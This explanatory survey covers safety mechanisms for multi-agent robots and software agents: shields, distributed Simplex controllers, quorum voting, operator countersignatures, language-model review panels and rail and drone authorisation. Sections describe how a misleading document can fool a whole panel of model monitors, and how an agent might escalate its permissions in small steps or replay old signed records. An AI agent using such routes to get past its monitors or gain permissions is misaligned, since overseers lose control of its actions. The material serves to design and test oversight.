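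The cars then learned to drive close together. Each run was scored by the sum of the gaps over 100 seconds, so lower was better. The shielded cars reached 26,435, or roughly 29 metres per gap, without breaking the rule. MAPPO, a standard method for training groups, used a penalty for unsafe states instead of a shield. Its best result was 16,854, or about 19 metres per gap, but its cars drove close enough to risk crashing. Part of the ten-metre difference is therefore due to the shield's safety guarantee. It is unknown how much closer the cars would have driven with a central shield, because nobody could compute one.

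In a second study, ten chemical production units pass material to one another. No tank may overflow, and units 9 and 10, which serve the customers, must not run empty. Unit 9 cannot ensure this by itself because its outside supplier may not cover the demand. Brorholt and colleagues therefore required that none of the ten units ever run empty, a stricter rule than the original, which lets the first eight do so. Each unit relies on those upstream of it. Computing the shields took less than a second. Under the same shields, the plant's running cost was 172 when the units learned one after another and 292 when a single learner controlled all of them, so the improvement came from the way the units learned.

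Ordering the agents works well when traffic or material flows one way. In the hospital corridor, the robot that comes first in the order cannot assume that the other will stay out, so it must either stay out itself or keep to a timetable the other can rely on. People also have to find the guarantees themselves. Brorholt and colleagues call this "an art" and leave automatic methods to future work.

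### Contracts certified as a whole

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) does not use the order. In its smallest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Only (1, 1) is unsafe, and (1, 0) gives the team the highest reward. If a shield allows each agent only the actions that are safe whatever the other does, both agents must choose 0. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 can safely choose either, so the team can choose (1, 0).

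A contract is a list of such promises, one for each agent, and each agent may rely on all the others. This circularity can make the promises worthless, because "I will keep my promise if you keep yours" remains true when both sides break their word. Adalat and colleagues therefore check the whole contract at once, before the agents start learning.

1. **Sufficiency.** The promises together must imply the group's safety rule.
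2. **Enforceability.** Software looks for a set of states in which every agent can have a non-empty list of permitted actions, such that any combination of listed actions keeps all the promises and leads to another state in the set. The starting state must belong to this set.
3. **Selection.** Contracts that pass both tests go into a library. During training, a separate procedure tries them out and favours those under which the team earns more.

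The group starts in the set, and no combination of permitted actions can take it out, so it stays safe at every step. The procedure changes contracts only between training episodes, so a badly chosen contract can reduce the reward but cannot make the group break the rule.

Each agent must also be able to work out its own list from the name of the current contract and what it has observed. It does not have to work out any other agent's list. This requirement resembles co-observability, but applies to the agent's whole list rather than a single forbidden event.

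At any moment, a contract still allows only a product set. In the example, it permits (0, 0) and (1, 0) but not (0, 1), which is also safe. The advantage over a cautious local check is that the team can choose which safe actions to keep. In the hospital, the team might give A the corridor in the morning and B the corridor in the afternoon.

The experiments covered six simulated tasks, with three runs of a million steps for each method. In three of the tasks, no ordinary divided shield exists for the chosen rule. In one of these, two agents stand on plates to hold doors open while a third runs through to a goal, and under the rule the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without promises, the holders might walk off at any time, so the fallback shield used for comparison bars the runner from the doors. Once the holders promise to stay, the runner can go through. In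 the tasks where ordinary divided shields exist, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with those shields, and nearly as much as a centrally controlled team.

For a small version of the car task, the software examined 12,001 candidate contracts and certified 22. For the door task, it examined two and certified one, so that task tested the promises but not the selection among them.

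The standard versions of the six tasks have only two or three agents. Certification must consider every joint state of the group combined with every state of the software that tracks each promise, so the preparation work grows as it does for a central shield. Contracts remove the need for messages during operation, but Brorholt and colleagues' fixed order is the method that has been used with ten cars.

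All three kinds of shield are limited to authorisation. They restrict which actions an agent may take, or hold it in place, and the agent's own planner or learned policy chooses among the remaining actions.

### A Simplex on every agent

Shields of this kind need a finite list of states and actions, which does not suit robots that can set any speed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* instead puts a complete Simplex on each robot, with an untrusted "advanced" controller and a trusted "baseline" controller. Each robot senses the positions and speeds of its neighbours but does not know what they will do next.

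The switching rule uses control barrier functions. A control barrier function h assigns each state a number that is zero or more where the system can stay safe and negative elsewhere. A command is acceptable if it keeps the rate of change of h above a limit that tightens as h approaches zero. The system can then move towards danger while h is large, but h cannot fall below zero.

For two robots that must stay at least d₀ apart, the function is

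h = √(4a(d − d₀)) − v

where d is the distance between them, v is the speed at which they are closing, and a is the hardest either can brake. If both brake fully, the closing speed falls at a rate of 2a, so they need a distance of v²/4a to stop. The function is zero when they have exactly that much room to spare. In the paper's flocking study, a is 5, d₀ is 2 and the top speed is 2.5. Two robots meeting head-on at top speed close at 5 and need 25/20 = 1.25 units to stop, so they must begin braking while at least 3.25 apart. They can sense each other at 4.

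The resulting limit applies to the two robots' commands together. If the pair needs 6 units of braking in total, A could supply 5 and B could supply 1, but they cannot agree on this split without communicating. The architecture therefore requires each robot to supply at least half, or 3 units. If both robots do so, they always satisfy the shared limit, but the rule excludes safe unequal splits.

Many times a second, each decision module predicts h for every neighbour over the next time step, assuming that its own robot follows the advanced controller and that the neighbour acts in the worst possible way. If any predicted value is negative, the baseline controller takes over. It picks the command that raises the values of h fastest, giving most weight to the neighbour closest to danger, while meeting its half of every shared limit. The advanced controller takes over again once h stays positive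 in a prediction over several steps.

This protects every pair. If A's advanced controller is in charge, A has already allowed for anything B might do in the next step, and the same holds for B. If both baseline controllers are in charge, their halves of the duty add up to the whole. The group's rule is that every pair stays apart, so the group is safe when all the pairs are. A limit on a total, such as the purchasing fleet's budget, does not break down into pairs, so the argument would not cover it.

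The flocking study simulated 15 robots for 50 seconds, once with simple flocking rules alone and once with the architecture added. The rules alone led to several violations before the flock settled at about 40 seconds. With the architecture, there were no violations and the flock settled at about 18 seconds. The baseline controllers were in control for 2.47% of the time on average, or a little over a second per robot. In the rover study, four robots drove through a series of points on collision courses, using advanced controllers that did not account for the other robots. The robots kept their distance throughout the 37-second run. Both studies report single simulated runs, which illustrate the method more than they test it.

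A third study concerns a microgrid, a small electricity network in which neighbouring power converters affect one another's voltage. Each converter must keep its own voltage within limits, and *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that the architecture kept the voltages within those limits. Because this rule already applies to each converter separately, the study does not test the sharing of duties.

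The baseline controller extends the method from authorisation into control. The decision module still accepts or rejects the advanced controller's command, but after a rejection the robot calculates its own new command at every step instead of just holding position. Engineers have to verify that calculation too.

### When duties conflict

The safety theorem assumes that the group starts in a recoverable state, that all the robots run their checks at the same moment, and that the baseline controller's problem has a solution whenever that controller is in charge. This last assumption can fail even when every pair of robots looks safe.

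Suppose three robots, A, B and C, have the flocking study's figures and are in a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other. B stands still in the middle. A and C approach from opposite sides at a speed of 2.5, and each is 2.5 units from B.

| Pair | Distance | Distance needed if both robots brake or move away |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.5 | 2.31 |
| B and C | 2.5 | 2.31 |
| A and C | 5.0 | 3.25 |

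All three pairs pass. But the figure of 2.31 assumes that B will move away, and B cannot move away from A without moving towards C. If B stays put, A needs 0.625 units to stop and ends up 1.875 from B, closer than the limit of 2. The same happens with C. No set of commands can now keep all three far enough apart.

The switching rule does not prevent this. If the robots check every tenth of a second, as in the study, A and C could each have been 2.75 from B at the previous check. At that distance, A and B would still have been recoverable one step later even if B had moved sharply towards A. The same is true of C and B, so the advanced controllers of A and C would both have stayed in control.

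One remedy is to assign the duties differently. Instead of splitting each duty in half, the designers can decide which robot carries it, and treat the choice as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers. Let x_AB be 1 if A is responsible for keeping clear of B and 0 if not, and let x_BA be the same for B. Then:

- for every pair, at least one robot must be responsible, so x_AB + x_BA ≥ 1
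- a robot with no room to move takes no duties, so x_BA = x_BC = 0
- among the assignments that remain, the program picks the one that costs least, for example in time lost to braking

In the corridor, the first two conditions make A and C each responsible for keeping clear of B. Either A or C can be responsible for keeping clear of the other.

The new assignment changes the safe distance. A must now be able to stop without help, so it has to begin braking at 2.625 from B instead of 2.31, and B must guarantee that it will not move towards A in the meantime. At a distance of 2.5 it is too late to reassign the duties. The robots also need the same version of the assignment. Otherwise, both might take on the same duty and brake more than necessary, or each might leave it to the other, so that neither brakes. Changing the assignment during operation therefore needs the kind of agreement that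 dividing the duties was supposed to avoid.

A later version of the Distributed Simplex paper, from 2022, adds another safeguard, which measures the range of commands the baseline controller would have and switches to it early if that range is too small. This gives a hemmed-in robot more time. But it does not solve the corridor case if each robot measures only its own range, because B is running out of commands while A and C have to brake, and each of them can sense only B.

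A more reliable approach is to make every robot keep a complete escape plan. Black-Box Simplex stores one such plan for the whole group. In a divided version, each robot announces and commits to its own plan, which ends in a stop. It may replace that plan only with one that stays clear of every plan its neighbours have announced. B's plan is to stay where it is, so A can accept a command only if braking afterwards would leave it at least 2 units from B. At top speed, A therefore never gets closer than 2.625 units. C follows the same rule, so the trap never forms.

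No baseline controller has to solve a new problem during an emergency, because each robot already holds a plan that is safe alongside the others. The check is also limited to authorisation again. It accepts or refuses a proposed plan, and the committed plan is the fallback. However, the robots slow down earlier than the pairwise rule would require, because none of them may rely on another's help.

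Commitment makes some communication necessary again. If A and C change their plans at the same moment, each checks against the other's old plan, and both may choose to stop in the same spot. Robots within communication range of each other therefore have to change plans one at a time. The range must also be long enough for a robot to receive another's plan before their stopping distances meet. For two of these robots approaching each other at top speed, that is 3.25 units plus the distance they cover while the message is in transit. A robot that has heard nothing from a neighbour must assume that the neighbour's last announced plan still stands, which is safe only if the neighbour is keeping to it.

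## Permission by vote and by human countersignature

Announced plans keep robots apart only if every robot announces its plan accurately. A hijacked robot could tell A that it will stop before the corridor and tell B that it will drive through. Engineers call a group member Byzantine if it may behave arbitrarily, including by sending conflicting messages to different members. A group with such members can still vote on who gets permission and leave the riskier decisions to a person.

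### How a quorum rules out conflicting permissions

Suppose seven robots vote on each use of the hospital corridor, and at most two of them are Byzantine. A and B request the same time slot. An honest robot signs at most one request per slot, and a request succeeds when it has signatures from a quorum, meaning a set number of members. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms*, use the standard formula for that number:

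q = ⌈(N + f + 1) / 2⌉

N is the size of the group, f is the largest number of Byzantine members it should tolerate, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here q = ⌈10 / 2⌉ = 5.

If requests A and B each had five signatures, that would make ten signatures from seven robots, so at least three robots would have signed both. At most two of those can be Byzantine, so at least one honest robot would have signed both, which honest robots never do. A and B therefore cannot both get permission.

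| Signatures needed | Fewest robots in both quorums | Can two Byzantine robots get A and B approved together? | Can they block every request by staying silent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 3 | No | No |
| 6 | 5 | No | Yes |

With six robots, two of them Byzantine, the formula still requires five signatures, but only four honest robots can sign. This is why such groups need at least 3f + 1 members. Even with seven robots, a vote may be inconclusive. If three honest robots sign for A and two for B, neither request reaches five signatures without Byzantine help, and the robots have to vote again.

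The proof also requires honest robots to keep a record of what they have signed. Suppose one restarts, loses its record of signing A's request, and signs B's. The two Byzantine robots can also sign both requests. If the other four honest robots split evenly, each request gets five signatures and passes. Qin and colleagues' implementation keeps the record in temporary memory, so its guarantee lasts only until a robot restarts.

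Tests of the voting used up to 100 separate programs on one computer, one of which deliberately signed conflicting records. Every honest program detected this, and no conflicting record passed. When a dishonest proposer asked the honest programs to sign two conflicting records, each signed one and refused the other.

All of this establishes that the robots agree, whatever they are voting on. If a door in the corridor is jammed shut but the robots' shared map shows it open, five honest robots will still agree to send A into the corridor.

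### Asking the vehicles that would have to give way

A vote of the whole fleet includes robots nowhere near the corridor. At a road junction, it makes more sense to ask only the affected vehicles and require all of them to agree. *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (Casimiro, Ekenstedt and Schiller, 2019) describes a protocol that does this. The paper's main case is a car turning left across oncoming traffic.

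1. **Request.** The car looks up its manoeuvre in a table based on the traffic rules, which lists the directions it must give way to. It asks every vehicle coming from those directions for permission.
2. **Grant.** A vehicle that agrees gives the turning car priority over itself and stays out of the junction until that car has left. Each vehicle can hold only one grant at a time.
3. **Turn.** Once the car has all the grants it needs, it turns.
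4. **Release.** After leaving the junction, it tells the other vehicles that they are free to go.

An earlier version of the protocol ended each grant with a timer, which could run out while a stalled car was still in the way. With an explicit release, the grant lasts as long as the car is there. But a lost release message could leave the other vehicles waiting forever, so the granting vehicles also use shared position data and a road map to work out whether the car has left. If that data is wrong, a grant can still end too early.

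If a request or a grant is lost, the turning car keeps waiting. Lost or slow messages therefore delay the car but do not send it into the path of a vehicle that has not agreed to give way. For this to hold, the car must know every vehicle it has to ask, because a vehicle missing from its list has not agreed to anything. Vehicles must also give grants only while they can still stop.

Casimiro and colleagues present proofs of correctness and fault tolerance, and simulations of the left turn with lost messages and noisy sensors. They report fewer dangerous situations and collisions, though some remained. Their fault model includes malicious driving, but requiring unanimous permission protects against only some of it. If an oncoming driver never grants permission, the turning car is no worse off than under ordinary traffic rules. A driver who grants permission and then drives on anyway can cause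 a crash, and a larger quorum would not help. Similarly, Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the signatures in their protocol limit what a fleet accepts but cannot stop a hijacked robot from running its own motors.

### Lost and late messages

The turning car can wait safely, but other group actions are dangerous unless everyone acts together. Suppose two hospital robots are to lift a bed, one at each end. Robot A sends "lift at noon", but it should not lift without confirmation that B received the message. B can acknowledge the message, but B then needs confirmation that the acknowledgement arrived, and so on.

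This is the coordinated attack problem, named after two armies that can win only by attacking at the same time. If any message may be lost, no exchange can guarantee that both robots lift or neither does, unless they never lift or would lift without any messages. In the shortest exchange that ends with both lifting, the sender of the last message cannot tell whether the message arrived, so it lifts either way. The other robot must then lift even if that message is lost, because otherwise the sender would lift alone. Both would therefore lift after a shorter exchange, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest.

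Sending a message repeatedly makes it more likely to get through. If each copy has a 10% chance of being lost, independently of the others, ten copies will all be lost about once in ten billion attempts. The losses are not independent if they share a cause, such as a metal door that blocks the radio link and stops all ten.

*Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues, 2025) describes NASA's CADRE mission, in which three rovers and a base station are meant to explore part of the Moon and drive in formation while taking radar measurements. The machines elect one of themselves as leader, which plans for the whole group. About five seconds before each task starts, the leader sends it to the machine that will carry it out.

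Each rover checks its own temperature, power and other limits and refuses any task that would break them, so an outdated plan does not force it beyond those limits. Only the leader can check conditions that involve several rovers. It cannot delay the start of a task on another rover, so it checks these conditions shortly after the start and while the task runs. If one rover fails, it informs the leader, which orders the others to abort.

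If the abort order is late, the remaining rovers carry on without coordination for a while. Rabideau and colleagues suspect that no design can avoid this when messages are slow. To make the order more likely to arrive on time, they reduce it to a single task number.

The consequences depend on speed. If the failure report and the abort order each took two seconds, a hospital robot moving at 1.2 metres per second would travel 4.8 metres before it received the abort order. A permission that lapses unless the leader renews it, say, every second would suit such a robot better, because a lost message would then stop the robot instead of letting it continue. On a poor radio link, though, the group would keep stopping unnecessarily, which is a good argument against using this kind of permission on the Moon.

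CADRE also guards against two servers giving orders at once. A new leader starts planning only after every participating machine has dropped the old leader's waiting tasks, finished or cleaned up the running ones, and confirmed that it is ready.

### Tightening by vote, loosening by signature

A system can combine voting and human approval according to the stakes. Qin and colleagues propose letting a fleet restrict its own robots by quorum, but requiring a human operator's signature to give a robot more freedom. Their "castes" are roles that each permit a certain set of actions. For example, a hospital robot with a low battery might change from deliveries to patrol, and later ask to change back.

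| Change of role | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| The new role permits only some of the old role's actions | A quorum of the fleet |
| The new role permits more, within limits that the operator set in advance | The operator, by countersigning |
| The operator has reserved the new role, such as delivering medication, or the change fits neither other case | The operator, after considering the case |

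A robot might exceed its limits in small steps if each request were measured from its current role. Suppose a robot's standard role lets it lift 20 kg, and the operator allows up to 10 kg more, for a maximum of 30 kg. The robot could take a role limited to 5 kg, then ask for 15, 25 and 35 kg in turn, adding only 10 kg each time. Qin and colleagues therefore measure every request from the standard role, so the request for 35 kg counts as 15 kg extra and fails.

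A change of role also needs a stated cause, such as a low battery, signed by the sensor that measured it, and the robot cannot supply this signature itself.

Four attacks each failed in all 7,500 trials: stepping down in order to climb back too far, climbing by repeated small requests, forging the operator's signature, and forging the cause. The rules exclude all four by design, so this result confirms only that the program follows its rules. A weaker version that checked only the operator's signature stopped the forged signatures but let through every attempt at the other three attacks. The system therefore also needs to check what a valid signature permits.

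The tests used only simulated robots. Approving a restriction took a median of 6.0 milliseconds for 10 robots and 17.7 for 100, compared with 2.1 and 4.8 without the protocol. Some attacks remain possible because the program accepts old signed records when they are presented again, which single-use permissions would prevent, and does not reject outdated sensor readings.

The scheme also involves less human judgement than it appears to. The operator can issue an allowance in advance, which covered 70% to 72% of the requests for more freedom. The others needed a live signature, for which the simulation assumed a typical round trip of 85 milliseconds, far too short for a person to consider the request. If 100 robots each made one such request an hour, the operator would face about 29 live decisions an hour, or one every two minutes. A larger allowance reduces this load, but the signature then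 mostly shows that a person set the limits rather than judged the individual request.

The asymmetry depends on the assumption that fewer permissions mean less danger. This is usually right, but a robot that gives up its permission to move while blocking a fire exit increases the danger. A faulty battery sensor model could send many robots into restricted roles at once, and the operator would have to release them. Because the limits apply to each robot separately, ten robots could each take on a permitted extra load and together overload a lift.

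### A consensus gate for three robot arms

*Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026) includes voting in a larger control system for robots and software agents. Each agent works in one of five "gears" that set how much it may do. A consensus gate makes actions depend on agreement among the agents, alongside other safety mechanisms. In 10,000 simulated episodes with three robot arms on an assembly task, the system detected 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a single-agent baseline, and detected them 3.5 times faster.

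These figures compare the whole system with one agent, so they do not isolate the effect of the gate. Counting votes probably contributed little. If each arm had a detector as weak as the baseline's, and an alarm from any of the three were enough, the system could detect at most 3 × 2.1% = 6.3% of anomalies. Requiring two or three arms to agree would lower that limit. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore come from better evidence, such as comparing the arms' measurements. A direct test of the gate would run the same system with and without it, and count anomalies detected, unsafe actions stopped and safe actions refused.

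### Language models as voters

Robots can calculate whether a corridor is free, but some proposals need judgement. Suppose a software agent is trying to fix an unresponsive database and proposes opening it to the whole internet. A simple permission check would allow this, because the agent has the right to change firewall settings and the command is correctly written.

In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) propose a panel of language models to judge such actions. The models come from different families and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Each model reviews the proposal and its supporting evidence in an isolated environment from which it cannot change anything. It then signs a vote that is valid only for that proposal, that evidence and the current state of the system.

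The system weights each approval by the voter's expertise and its record of being right when confident. If three voters of equal weight approve with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the total is 2.3, which passes a threshold of 2 but not one of 2.5. The threshold rises with the possible damage, and certain specialists can veto a proposal. A separate gate then checks the votes and recomputes which voters the rules should have selected, so nobody can substitute a panel more likely to approve.

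He and Yu tested a prototype on invented changes to computer systems, using panels of two, four or seven models depending on the risk.

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One model reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of identical models | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The identical panel did no better than the single reviewer at stopping unsafe changes, although the two did not necessarily use the same model. The mixed panel's 0.3% is about two approvals in 600 trials. Those trials covered only 120 unsafe changes, each tested five times. He and Yu generated the changes from templates and checked the labels themselves. The result is promising, but it is weak evidence about rare failures in a real company. The panel also typically took 1.45 to 4.12 seconds per decision, which suits database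 changes better than moving robots.

### How shared errors cancel extra votes

He and Yu also tested the mixed panel with fully correlated voter mistakes, and it approved 8.4% of unsafe changes. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) develops this problem further. In that paper, an "honest" voter is one that follows the voting rules. Such a voter can still be wrong, and voters that share training data, evidence or tools can all be wrong together.

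Suppose each model has a 10% chance of approving a certain unsafe action. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least five of seven approve it is

21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.00018

or about 1 in 5,700. Now suppose that in 2% of cases a misleading document fools all the models at once. In the other cases they err independently, just often enough to keep each model's overall error rate at 10%.

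| Voters | Approvals needed | Unsafe approval, independent errors | Unsafe approval, 2% shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 7 | 5 | 0.018% | 2.01% |
| 21 | 15 | 3 in 100 billion | 2.00% |

With the shared error, going from one voter to seven helps a great deal, but tripling the panel to 21 adds almost nothing. Even a unanimous vote of a thousand models would be wrong in 2% of cases. He and Yu prove that, in general, the chance of an unsafe approval cannot be lower than the chance of an event that makes a quorum of voters wrongly approve.

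Measuring how often pairs of voters err together can hide this danger. In the example, the correlation between any two voters' errors is only about 0.18, yet unsafe approvals are over a hundred times as common as they would be if errors were independent. The mixed-panel design chooses its voters partly by limiting this pairwise correlation, though He and Yu warn in the later paper that pairwise figures do not determine how often a whole quorum fails.

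They add mistaken voters to the quorum arithmetic. Let e be the most honest voters that will wrongly approve the same unsafe action, and u the most that will fail to approve a safe one. A quorum q must satisfy three conditions:

- q > f + e, so that dishonest and mistaken voters together cannot approve an unsafe action
- q > (N + f) / 2, so that conflicting permissions cannot both pass
- q ≤ N − f − u, so that safe actions can still pass when dishonest voters stay silent

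With seven voters, two of them Byzantine, and a quorum of five, the first condition allows two mistaken approvals. The last condition allows no mistaken refusals, because all five honest voters must sign. With nine voters, two of them still Byzantine, and a quorum of six, the group can tolerate three mistaken approvals and one mistaken refusal.

Sometimes no quorum size can both block unsafe actions and let safe ones through. In He and Yu's illustration, seven copies of one model include at most one Byzantine voter, but up to five others may approve the same unsafe action and two may reject a safe one. Blocking the unsafe action then requires a quorum of seven, while getting the safe one approved requires a quorum of at most four. A mixed panel with two mistaken approvals and one mistaken refusal can use a quorum of exactly five. These numbers are invented, and a real operator would have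 to estimate them from tests. A few hundred tests cannot show that a failure happens less than once in a million cases, and an attacker may look for cases the tests missed.

A different kind of check, such as a set of fixed rules, can catch cases that extra votes cannot. The fixed rules in He and Yu's experiment caught 65.3% of unsafe changes. If similar rules caught the same share of the cases that fool every model, the 2% would fall to about 0.7%. Fixed rules do not read a misleading document as a model does, so they may well catch some of these cases, but how many depends on the rules.

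### When the agents belong to different organisations

Shared failure also matters when several organisations run agents in one place. Suppose four of the seven hospital robots belong to a cleaning contractor and three to the hospital. An attacker who takes over the contractor's server controls four robots, so the assumption of at most two Byzantine members no longer holds. The four could get both requests approved if one honest robot signed A and a different honest robot signed B.

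Giving each organisation one vote is safer than giving each robot one, partly because a company could otherwise gain votes by buying more robots. By the same formula, a group of four organisations can tolerate one dishonest member with a quorum of three. A group of two cannot tolerate any, so both must sign and either can block the other.

But a vote is often the wrong way to settle such questions, because three contractors could outvote the hospital about its own corridor. Each organisation could instead sign for the part of a shared action it is responsible for. If a contractor's robot is to carry controlled drugs through the corridor, the contractor would sign for the robot, the pharmacy for the drugs and the hospital for the corridor. All three would have to sign the same proposal, including the route and the time. Otherwise the pharmacy might approve delivery through a locked corridor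 while the hospital approves a route through the public entrance.

This arrangement lets an organisation keep its rules private, since the others see only its answer. The robot's planner still needs a reason for each refusal, but a limited reason such as "public area" does not reveal the rest of the policy.

Someone must also have the authority to set and change the shared rules. Qin and colleagues assume a single operator whose signature everyone accepts, so their design does not cover organisations that distrust one another. Their asymmetry could still be a reasonable starting point for such organisations. Any organisation could immediately withdraw permission for its own property or robots, but loosening a shared rule would need a signature from every organisation it affects.

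## Rail, drone and road systems that separate permission from driving

Train companies that compete for passengers all accept the same system for granting permission to use the track, so they seldom have to negotiate over who grants it. Parts of European airspace have a similar system for drones, and researchers have tried one with cars at junctions. In all three, deciding whether a vehicle may use a shared space is separate from choosing its journey and from driving it.

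| | Rail | Drones | Roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Traffic management system or signaller | Drone operator | A car, or a server planning for several cars |
| Who authorises | Interlocking and radio block centre | Certified service provider | Junction manager, or each car involved |
| What counts as a conflict | Two trains need the same track | Two flights overlap in space and time | Two cars need the same part of the junction at once |
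| Who drives | Driver or automatic system | Pilot or autopilot | The car's own software |
| Stage of use | Everyday operation | Designated airspace and approved operations | Simulations and a few test drives |

### Rail: a locked route and a movement authority

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is gradually replacing Europe's national signalling systems. UIC, the international railway association, distinguishes ETCS, which controls permission to move, from a management layer, which acts as the planner by using timetables and running data to decide how trains should run.

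Rail authorisation has two parts. An interlocking system controls signals and points (the movable rails that direct trains between tracks) so that they cannot be set in an unsafe combination. The radio block centre then uses the route and track occupancy from the interlocking to calculate each train's movement authority (RailwayNews, *What is an RBC (Radio Block Centre)?*, 2025). The European Union Agency for Railways' *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (2023) defines a movement authority as permission to run to a specific location within the constraints of the infrastructure.

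The driver controls the train, and onboard equipment applies the brakes if the train goes too fast or is about to run past the end of its authority. In automatic driving mode, software replaces the driver and the protection stays the same.

Suppose a local train and an express approach a junction on different lines, and both need the track beyond it.

1. The traffic management system requests a route for the local train.
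2. The interlocking checks that the track is free and that no other train has a claim on it. It also checks the overlap, a stretch beyond the stopping point that must stay empty in case the train brakes worse than expected. It then moves the points and locks them.
3. The radio block centre sends the local train an authority that runs through the junction.
4. The express is running early, so the traffic management system requests the same track for it. The interlocking refuses, and the authority of the express still ends before the junction.

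The planner can now leave the order as it is or try to take back the local train's permission. Suppose the local train is travelling at 100 km/h, needs 5 seconds to receive the message and react, and brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared. It will travel 139 metres before braking and 551 metres while braking, a total of 690 metres. ETCS lets the radio block centre propose a shorter authority, which the on-board equipment accepts only if the train can still brake in time. If the train is 1,500 metres from the junction, the equipment accepts the proposal and the interlocking can release the points for the express, but if the train is only 400 metres away, the equipment rejects it and the express has to wait.

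The interlocking works without data on which train is late or carries more passengers. Rail engineers call functions like the timetable non-vital. ERA defines non-vital functions as those whose failure does not directly endanger traffic or weaken the signalling system. A faulty timetable program may send the wrong train first, but it cannot give two trains the same track.

This split lets engineers concentrate the most demanding checks on the vital part. In *Traffic CS System Concept*, Chadwick, Golebniak and colleagues (2025) assign the lowest integrity level to functions that have no safety role or whose tolerable failure rate is above one per 100,000 hours (about 11 years). The strictest rail level allows less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

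### When a train loses contact or must stop early

A train that loses radio contact still has its last movement authority, which ends at a known place. Depending on the railway's settings, the train either brakes after a certain time without messages or carries on, but it may not pass that place. Some sections of an authority also have a timer, and the authority becomes shorter when the timer runs out. An authority with a fixed end is safer than open-ended permission because the train can stop at the right place without receiving another message. The authority protects other trains only while the track up to its end stays reserved.

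A danger such as a landslide may require many trains' movement authorities to change at once. *Reducing Movement Permission by signaller action for an area* (2026), an interim proposal from Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, describes a system that lets a signaller draw an emergency area on a screen and choose a maximum speed, which is zero by default. The system recalculates the movement authority of every supervised train in or approaching the area. It allows each driver enough room to brake under control, because sudden emergency braking can damage heavy freight trains and stop trains in unsuitable places. A train that leaves the area gets its original limits back.

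The system cannot do this for unsupervised trains, so the signaller has to identify them and contact their drivers. Complete mediation therefore has gaps on railways too. ETCS has a mode in which the driver takes full responsibility for the train's movement, and staff can disconnect the on-board equipment from the brakes. These exceptions let staff move a train when equipment fails, but they make a long failure of the signalling system more dangerous than if trains simply stopped.

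Safety reviewers of the emergency proposal objected that drawing a boundary takes time when a quick response is essential, and suggested preset areas. They also raised the case of a train that never confirms its new limits because of radio interference. Europe's Rail lists these comments as open.

Interlockings date from the nineteenth century, so rail has by far the longest operating record of the three fields. But a safety-critical system can still fail without showing a fault. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch investigated one such failure, which occurred on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales in October 2017. After an automatic restart, the ETCS computer stopped sending temporary speed limits to trains, while a screen in the control centre showed the limits as loaded. One train approached a level crossing at about 80 km/h instead of 30 km/h. Staff discovered the fault because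 a driver reported a problem with the display in his cab.

### A sharper split in the next European design

In RCA (2019), a design by European railway infrastructure managers, a plan execution program requests a protected stretch of track, and separate safety logic checks that the request breaks no safety rule. Europe's Rail's *Traffic CS Technical Design Decisions* (2026) develops a similar split between a Plan Execution System and a European Trackside Protection System.

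Conventional interlockings usually allow only routes that engineers have listed in advance. Under the new approach, as Chadwick and colleagues define it, a permitted movement may end anywhere on the track that the safety rules allow. The authoriser can therefore permit more movements, but engineers have to verify general rules instead of a finite list of routes.

Rail has a long-established authority, but people disagree about how to prove that its decisions are safe. The 2026 document is a draft, and one reviewer approved its opening chapter only on condition that a safety demonstration follows. Europe's national safety authorities also lack common assessment criteria, which has led to different systems in different countries. Europe's Rail therefore includes optional settings that let a country restrict the general design, for example to something like fixed routes.

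### Drones: from flight request to activation

EU Implementing Regulation 2021/664 has applied since January 2023 in U-space, the regulation's term for airspace that a member state has designated for managed drone traffic. Under Article 10, a drone operator needs authorisation from a certified service provider for each flight.

Suppose drone A has permission to fly along a river from 10:00 to 10:10. Drone B's operator requests a flight across the river at the same height from 10:08 to 10:15. The provider checks that the request is complete, respects airspace restrictions, and does not overlap in space and time with any flight already authorised. The two flights overlap for two minutes, so the provider rejects B's request, but it may suggest that B leave later. Special operations such as medical or police flights have priority. If two flights have equal priority, the one requested first takes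 precedence.

When the drone is ready for an accepted flight, the operator must ask the provider to activate the authorisation and wait for confirmation before starting. The provider keeps checking authorisations against new restrictions and crewed aircraft, and changes or withdraws authorisations if necessary. For example, it may withdraw B's authorisation because a rescue helicopter is approaching. If B is already in the air, withdrawing its authorisation does not move it out of the helicopter's path, so operators must also have contingency procedures, such as landing at a chosen site.

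The industry standard ASTM F3548 sets out how competing providers serving the same airspace can coordinate without a single central authoriser. Each provider uses a shared discovery service to find out which others have flights nearby. Every flight plan has a version code, like the version number in the hospital robot's corridor permission. To register a new flight, a provider must submit the current codes for all the relevant plans. If a code is out of date, the service rejects the registration until the provider fetches the new plan and checks again.

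This prevents two providers from approving conflicting flights at the same moment. However, the discovery service checks only that B's provider has the latest plans. B's provider checks for conflicts itself, so if its software is faulty, it could still register a flight that crosses A's route.

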